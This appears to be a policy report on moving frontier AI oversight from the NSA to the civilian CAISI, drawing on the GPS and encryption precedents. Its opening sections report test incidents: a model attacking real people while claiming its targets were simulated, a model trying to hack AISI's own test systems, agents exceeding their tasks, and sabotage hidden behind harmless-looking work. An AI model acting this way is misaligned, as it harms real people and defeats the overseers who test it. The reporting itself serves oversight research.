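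Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. In July, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believed. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it may not last in ordinary use.

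Models also try to cheat. AISI once accidentally set a hacking test that was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage. AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because its automatic monitor may miss some.

Finally, a test before release may come too late. Risks now arise while companies are still developing a model, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). An agent that misbehaves inside the laboratory can do harm before any government has tested it.

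### Which of these problems the NSA would share

The NSA would share nearly all of these problems. Its hackers would probably elicit more of a model's capabilities than most civilian testers could, which would make a failed test more informative. But their security clearances wouldn't stop a model from noticing a test, cheating on it or misbehaving too rarely to be caught.

Containing tests is also a problem for any tester. AISI found 19 cases, in 10 of 122 runs, in which agents had gone beyond their task. In one, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).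 By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

Developers choose whether to give security or civilian agencies access to their models. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so. The American framework for hacking tests is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so an NSA test of an unreleased model depends on the developer's cooperation as much as a CAISI test does.

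Secrecy is mostly a problem for the classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Because these tests are so uncertain, outside checking matters more than it would for a simple measurement.

The condition of verification capacity is therefore partly met, whichever agency does the testing. An overseer can verify many of a model's dangerous capabilities, but cannot yet verify that the model will behave safely.

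### CAISI's money, staff and standing

CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Its parent agency, NIST, is also still building tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July the agency announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data, so developers cannot train them on the answers.

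CAISI's budget is small, about $15 million this year. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, so a third of the budget is temporary. Congress gave the Office of Space Commerce $52.5 million for 2026, more than three times CAISI's budget, and that office still cannot replace the military's collision warnings. In June a House committee considered a bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed.

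Skilled staff and secure test sites are more expensive than computing, which is not the main obstacle to civilian oversight. Britain's AISI paid roughly $85 for each full run of a leading Anthropic model on its simulated networks. It has more than three times CAISI's staff.

CAISI also has weak standing in the government, and no company or agency has to act on its findings. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

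The condition is partly met. CAISI could probably take on the hacking tests if the NSA lent it experts and classified computers, but any administration or Congress could easily cut its budget. NIST's long dependence on the NSA's cryptographers is a reason to doubt that borrowed experts would be enough.

### Could customer checks replace a broad restriction?

Porteous and Kaplan use GPS to examine which restrictions last. Civilian engineers got around the deliberate error in the signal, but not the encryption, which blocked access to the military code altogether. Porteous and Kaplan think today's model safeguards resemble the deliberate error. Anthropic's Fable, for example, sends certain questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, but Fable still has the underlying ability.

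They do not think the GPS restriction was a failure, since it gave the Pentagon time to build something better. Their main criticism is that it applied worldwide when the danger was in a few places. For AI, they suggest that general limits may help for a while, but targeted denial, the counterpart of regional jamming, would last longer. Companies would check who their customers are, refuse service to identified actors and monitor use at the point of access.

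Porteous and Kaplan admit that the GPS analogy is imperfect. The government built GPS and controlled it from the start, whereas AI has no single programme office or chokepoint, and more than a dozen laboratories are not far behind the leaders. GPS also stayed largely the same for over a decade, while AI models improve almost every month. Better safeguards might include verified computing, or hardware that can prove what it is running, but Porteous and Kaplan complain that research on these receives very little funding.

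Targeted denial suits AI better than GPS in one respect. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers knows which account sent each request and can close that account, whereas a GPS satellite broadcasts its signal without identifying who receives it. OpenAI went further in June, when it initially offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Checking millions of ordinary customers is harder, as Anthropic found when it had no quick way to establish their nationality. A determined attacker can also use someone else's account.

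The comparison with GPS does not hold for open-weight models. Regional jamming also blocked the corrected signals that had let users get around the old GPS restriction, but a company that refuses a customer blocks access only to its own models. AISI notes that developers cannot universally apply monitoring or user bans once the weights are public. A hacker refused by every American company could wait a few months and download a comparable model. Targeted denial of closed models therefore works only as long as a general restriction on them would, although it burdens legitimate users much less.

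Rapid model progress is a weaker objection to customer checks than to other safeguards. In under six months, Anthropic's best public model went from Fable 5, which scored below 337 on Raschka's index, to Fable 5.2, which scored 368. A filter that reliably blocked dangerous answers from Fable 5 might fail on Fable 5.2, but a list of refused customers would remain useful because it does not depend on what the model can do.

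Targeted denial is least effective against harm a model causes by its own actions. When Mythos 5 attacked real people in July, the customer was AISI, a British government institute testing it for safety, which any sensible check would have approved. GPS offers no precedent for this problem because a satellite signal does not act on its own. The alternatives would be to limit what an agent can reach and to monitor what it does. AISI began doing more of both after the incident, but its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

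AISI has given one example of the difficulty. It tested models in situations where they had already been reasoning about sabotage, and looked for cases where they continued it while presenting their work as harmless. It found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 65 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Anthropic models, and does not know why.

The condition that a substitute control exists is therefore partly met. Companies could apply customer checks to closed models now, but nobody has a comparable safeguard for open-weight models, or a safeguard proven to stop a model that causes harm without any malicious user.

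### Can hacking be separated from everything else?

The government already divides this work by type of risk. The NSA has the final say on hacking tests, CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, and civilian bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission deal with harm to consumers. A biologist checking whether a model helps with a pathogen doesn't need to know what the NSA can do to a foreign network, and neither does an official investigating a misleading chatbot.

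A release is much harder to divide, because one model contains all these abilities. If a model is held back at the NSA's request because of its hacking skill, patients and programmers can't use it either. Companies can partly separate uses by blocking some subjects for the public and allowing them for approved customers, but only to the extent that the blocks work. Anthropic did this by selling Fable and Mythos as separate products.

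The armed forces also rely on the same commercial models as everyone else, much as soldiers in the Gulf War relied on civilian GPS receivers. The Defense Department had its own network, MILNET, before it gave up the internet backbone, but it has no equivalent for AI. It can, however, use a company's model without taking it away from civilians, which was not true of the atomic bombs, so the condition is partly met. The NSA could keep the hacking tests that serve its own missions while a civilian agency decided what the results meant for a commercial release.

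### Is the threat receding?

Officials had more reasons for alarm at the end of 2026 than at the beginning, including China's progress in AI. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported in July that analysts thought the new model could bring China within weeks of the United States. By Raschka's count, the model was 95 days behind when it came out, so the analysts overestimated it, but the worry did not depend on the exact number.

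Another was the series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies during tests. October brought a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also suspects that much of the activity was defenders finding and repairing flaws, and sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working.

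In the earlier cases, alarm of this kind moved functions towards security control, as with the atomic bombs after the Korean War began. After Britain's own incident, though, the institute that had lost control of its agents kept the job, and the security agency helped it improve. Rising fear does not have to move oversight to a security agency, but it makes a move to a civilian one unlikely. This condition is the only one that is clearly not met.

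The table compares AI with the six historical cases. AI's marks are closest to those for encryption exports between 1996 and 2000 and for satellites in 1996, differing from each in three of the seven. Encryption stayed with Commerce, but Congress reversed the satellite transfer within three years, after a scandal over China.

| Condition | Frontier AI, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial maturity | Met | Companies built and sold the models from the start |
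| Availability elsewhere | Partly met | Open-weight models are about three months behind in general ability and four to seven in hacking |
| Substitute control | Partly met | Customer checks work only for closed models and do not stop a model's own misconduct |
| Verification capacity | Partly met | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot prove safe behaviour |
| Civilian agency with money and staff | Partly met | CAISI has skilled people, about $15 million and no power to make anyone act on its findings |
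| Separable military needs | Partly met | Agencies can divide the tests, but one release decision covers every use |
| Fall in perceived threat | Not met | Rivalry with China and the 2026 incidents have increased alarm |

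## How could a transfer of AI oversight be arranged?

The NSA director's power to designate covered frontier models comes from an executive order, so a president could give it to the Commerce Department with another order. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model in the United States would take an act of Congress. By late November 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would change who oversees frontier AI.

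### What a president can do alone

A president can decide which agencies test models, which ones advise, and who sees the classified results. A president can also ask companies for promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight in the September accord.

The government needs legal authority to force a company to do something. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Executive Order 14409 cites no statute that could support a licensing requirement, so its pre-release access is voluntary.

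The main way around this limit is export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June. A president who wanted licensing without Congress would probably rely on that law, though no court has decided whether it allows this.

Money is harder to move than duties because federal law bars agencies from shifting funds between appropriation accounts unless Congress has authorised it. One agency may pay another for work, so the NSA could pay CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, to run the hacking tests. CAISI would then depend for funding on the agency it was meant to replace.

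### The proposals

| Proposal | What it would change | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts CAISI and its testing into law | Passed a House committee in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | Has CAISI license private auditors | Discussion draft, since split into smaller bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Gives Commerce rule-making and emergency powers over models | In committee; sponsors have outlined a revision |
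| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Has the Defense Department set reporting rules for its AI suppliers | Proposed in the Senate by early October |
| Amodei's outline | Lets the government block risky training | Published in November |
| Cantwell–Rounds letter | Expands testing by CAISI and the Energy Department | A request, without legal force |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Adds outside assessors and published criteria to the executive order | Published in October; probably needs no new law |

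#### Putting CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the least ambitious bill, has advanced furthest, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would establish CAISI by statute inside NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the centre sign voluntary agreements to run classified tests, including of hacking ability. The bill takes nothing away from the NSA, so the government could end up with two classified testing programmes.

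The centre would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence, the head of CISA and the White House science office. The NSA keeps its threshold secret. But the centre's director could choose whether to publish any evaluation, so officials could tell the centre to stop publishing, as they did in June.

Another clause would stop any government from using information to regulate a company's related activities if the company gave that information to the centre. Companies would have less to fear from cooperating, but Commerce might be unable to act on a danger that its own centre knew about. It is unclear whether the clause covers what testers discover themselves.

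The bill authorises up to $20 million a year, which Congress may or may not fund. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

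The Commerce Secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce. Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a president to abolish it or move it to another department. But the director would have no fixed term, so the White House could still remove one after four days, as it did with Collin Burns in April.

#### Auditors and emergency orders

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). CAISI would have left NIST but stayed in Commerce, and it would have licensed private auditors. Large developers would have had to hire one but could have ignored its recommendations. The auditors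 would have sent their findings to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most Democrats thought the draft overrode too many state laws, according to Transformer, and its sponsors turned to narrower bills.

Of these, the FRONTIER Act would transfer the most power. It reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee share jurisdiction over it. A new under secretary of commerce would write safety rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

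The under secretary would have to review these thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds, and the under secretary could not lower them to cover it.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model in an emergency, when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would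 have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The two orders would last 135 days, or about four and a half months, if run back to back. Open-weight models take roughly four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so the orders would expire at about the time they stopped being useful.

No other federal official, including those at the NSA, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use export controls by giving a different reason. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the armed forces and the NSA could probably keep using a model that the public could not.

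*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. An under secretary appointed this way would be poorly placed to resist a Secretary who wanted to favour or punish a company. The sponsors have since outlined a revision with a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

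In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more continuous form of control, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No agency now decides what companies may train, so Congress would have to choose one to do so. Anthropic would have to obey the same rules, but smaller rivals might find them harder to afford.

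#### More oversight by the Defense Department

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would extend the military's role. It covers AI companies with Defense Department deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights, report national security incidents such as theft within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

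The department already has an interest in this information as a buyer, and the bill takes no function from Commerce. But the companies sell much the same models to civilians, so the Pentagon could end up knowing more about commercial AI than CAISI does. The duty to report would also depend on having a contract, so a developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would not have to report to it, however dangerous its models were.

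#### After the midterms

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which leaves little time to pass them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Faisal writes that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would not advance.

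Democrats won both houses in November. Frank Pallone, whom Faisal counts as a supporter of stronger oversight, is likely to take over that committee. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is now possible. Yet several committees still claim jurisdiction over AI, and Trump can veto any bill, which Congress could override only with two-thirds of each house. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation.

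#### Changes that need no new law

Some proposals would need only the administration's agreement. On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want CAISI to have the money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also want CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with private testers adding to their work.

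The changes requested in the letter would strengthen civilian testing without requiring the NSA to give anything up. In a second letter to Clayton, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, senators asked for NIST to write standards for defensive AI tools and for CISA to speed their adoption. In both letters, senators asked an intelligence official to give civilian agencies more work.

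The Federation of American Scientists would leave the NSA with the final decision on which models to designate. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the standards. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to a model. The research centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff already work with secret material. But many of the centres depend on Defense Department money, so they would be better at catching the NSA's technical errors than at resisting its interests.

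### The British model

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a civilian body can use intelligence expertise without an intelligence agency in charge. It is part of the government's science and technology department but has ties to the intelligence agency GCHQ and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who wrote the 2019 thesis on how governments control powerful technologies, also advises the prime minister on AI.

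| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million |
| Staff | Smaller | More than three times as many |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Publication | Told to stop publishing its reviews in June | Publishes many of its findings |

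The institute has more employees and more money per employee, which may explain much of its success. Its job is also easier in one respect, because Britain does not use it to decide whether companies may release models. It has therefore never had to defend a refusal to a company or a minister. Its access to models depends on companies' goodwill, as Anthropic showed by releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy the institute, because the two governments work differently.

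### Design choices

Earlier transfers suggest moving one function at a time, as the government did when it divided satellite export controls between Commerce and State in 2014. For AI, CAISI could lead the testing of commercial models for hacking ability while the NSA kept testing the models the armed forces use. Any split needs a list of who does what, because the partial satellite move of 1992 left some launches in China unmonitored.

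A transfer also needs a trigger that someone outside the two agencies can check. In 2000 the Pentagon judged when it was ready to stop degrading civilian GPS. That worked because the Pentagon had come to accept the change, but an agency that wanted to keep its role could declare itself unready every year.

A yearly published decision would make such delay visible. The 1996 GPS directive called for annual decisions from 2000, but Clinton ended the restriction that year. The process was therefore used only once, which is thin evidence that it works. Reopening the question every year could also leave companies unsure which agency they will deal with next. A yearly cycle suits decisions about who does the testing better than decisions about particular models, which become outdated within months.

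Money and staff should move along with the duty, as happened with atomic energy but not with satellite collision warnings.

The civilian agency also needs enough access to secret evidence to repeat the security agency's tests, instead of accepting the results unchecked, as NIST agreed to do in 1989. H.R. 9363 would allow CAISI to run classified tests and require the director to consult the intelligence agencies, but it would not require those agencies to share their methods.

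Finally, the order or law should state the condition that would return oversight to the agency that had it before. In 1999 Congress returned authority over every commercial satellite to the State Department, when a narrower rule might have returned only the supervision of launches. Opponents of the transfer might try to bring about the condition, so it has to be one they can't easily cause.

### An illustration: a schedule for pre-release access

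The schedule below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It applies the form of the GPS directive to the 30-day early access in Executive Order 14409. CAISI would replace the NSA as lead, and the NSA would continue to advise.

| Element | GPS | Illustration for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Ten years from March 1996 | Two years from the new order |
| Trigger | The armed forces can block GPS in a chosen region | CAISI's testers match the NSA's on 90 per cent of tasks |
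| Who checks the trigger | The Pentagon | An outside assessor with security clearances |
| Who advises | The Defense Secretary, with Transportation and the CIA | The Commerce and Defense Secretaries, separately |
| Who decides | The president, each year from 2000 | The president, by 1 December each year, in a published notice |
| Default if nobody decides | The restriction continues | CAISI takes the lead if it has met the trigger; otherwise the NSA keeps it for another year |

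To apply the trigger, both teams would test the same models separately for the same length of time. Suppose the NSA's testers got the year's models to complete 120 classified hacking tasks. CAISI would meet the trigger if its own testers got the models to complete at least 108 of them, or 90 per cent. The comparison would show whether CAISI could test models about as well as the NSA does, but it would not reveal dangers that both teams missed. The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary.

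Each model would also have its own timetable. The developer would give both agencies access on day 1, the agencies would finish testing by day 20, and CAISI would send the developer a written summary by day 25. On day 30 the developer could go ahead, even if the testers had not finished, unless the government used another legal power to stop it.

If CAISI had not met the trigger after two years, the whole arrangement would lapse unless the president published a renewal. The NSA would therefore have a reason to help CAISI succeed, since it could lose its early access if CAISI failed. After a transfer, the NSA would resume the lead for up to a year if the assessor found that CAISI had leaked test material or had reported late on two models in one year. A cut to CAISI's budget would not return the lead to the NSA, since otherwise the White House could reverse the transfer by proposing less money.

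The president could set up all of this by order, since developers would still be taking part voluntarily, and could cancel it just as easily. Only a statute could hold a White House to the default if it disliked the result.
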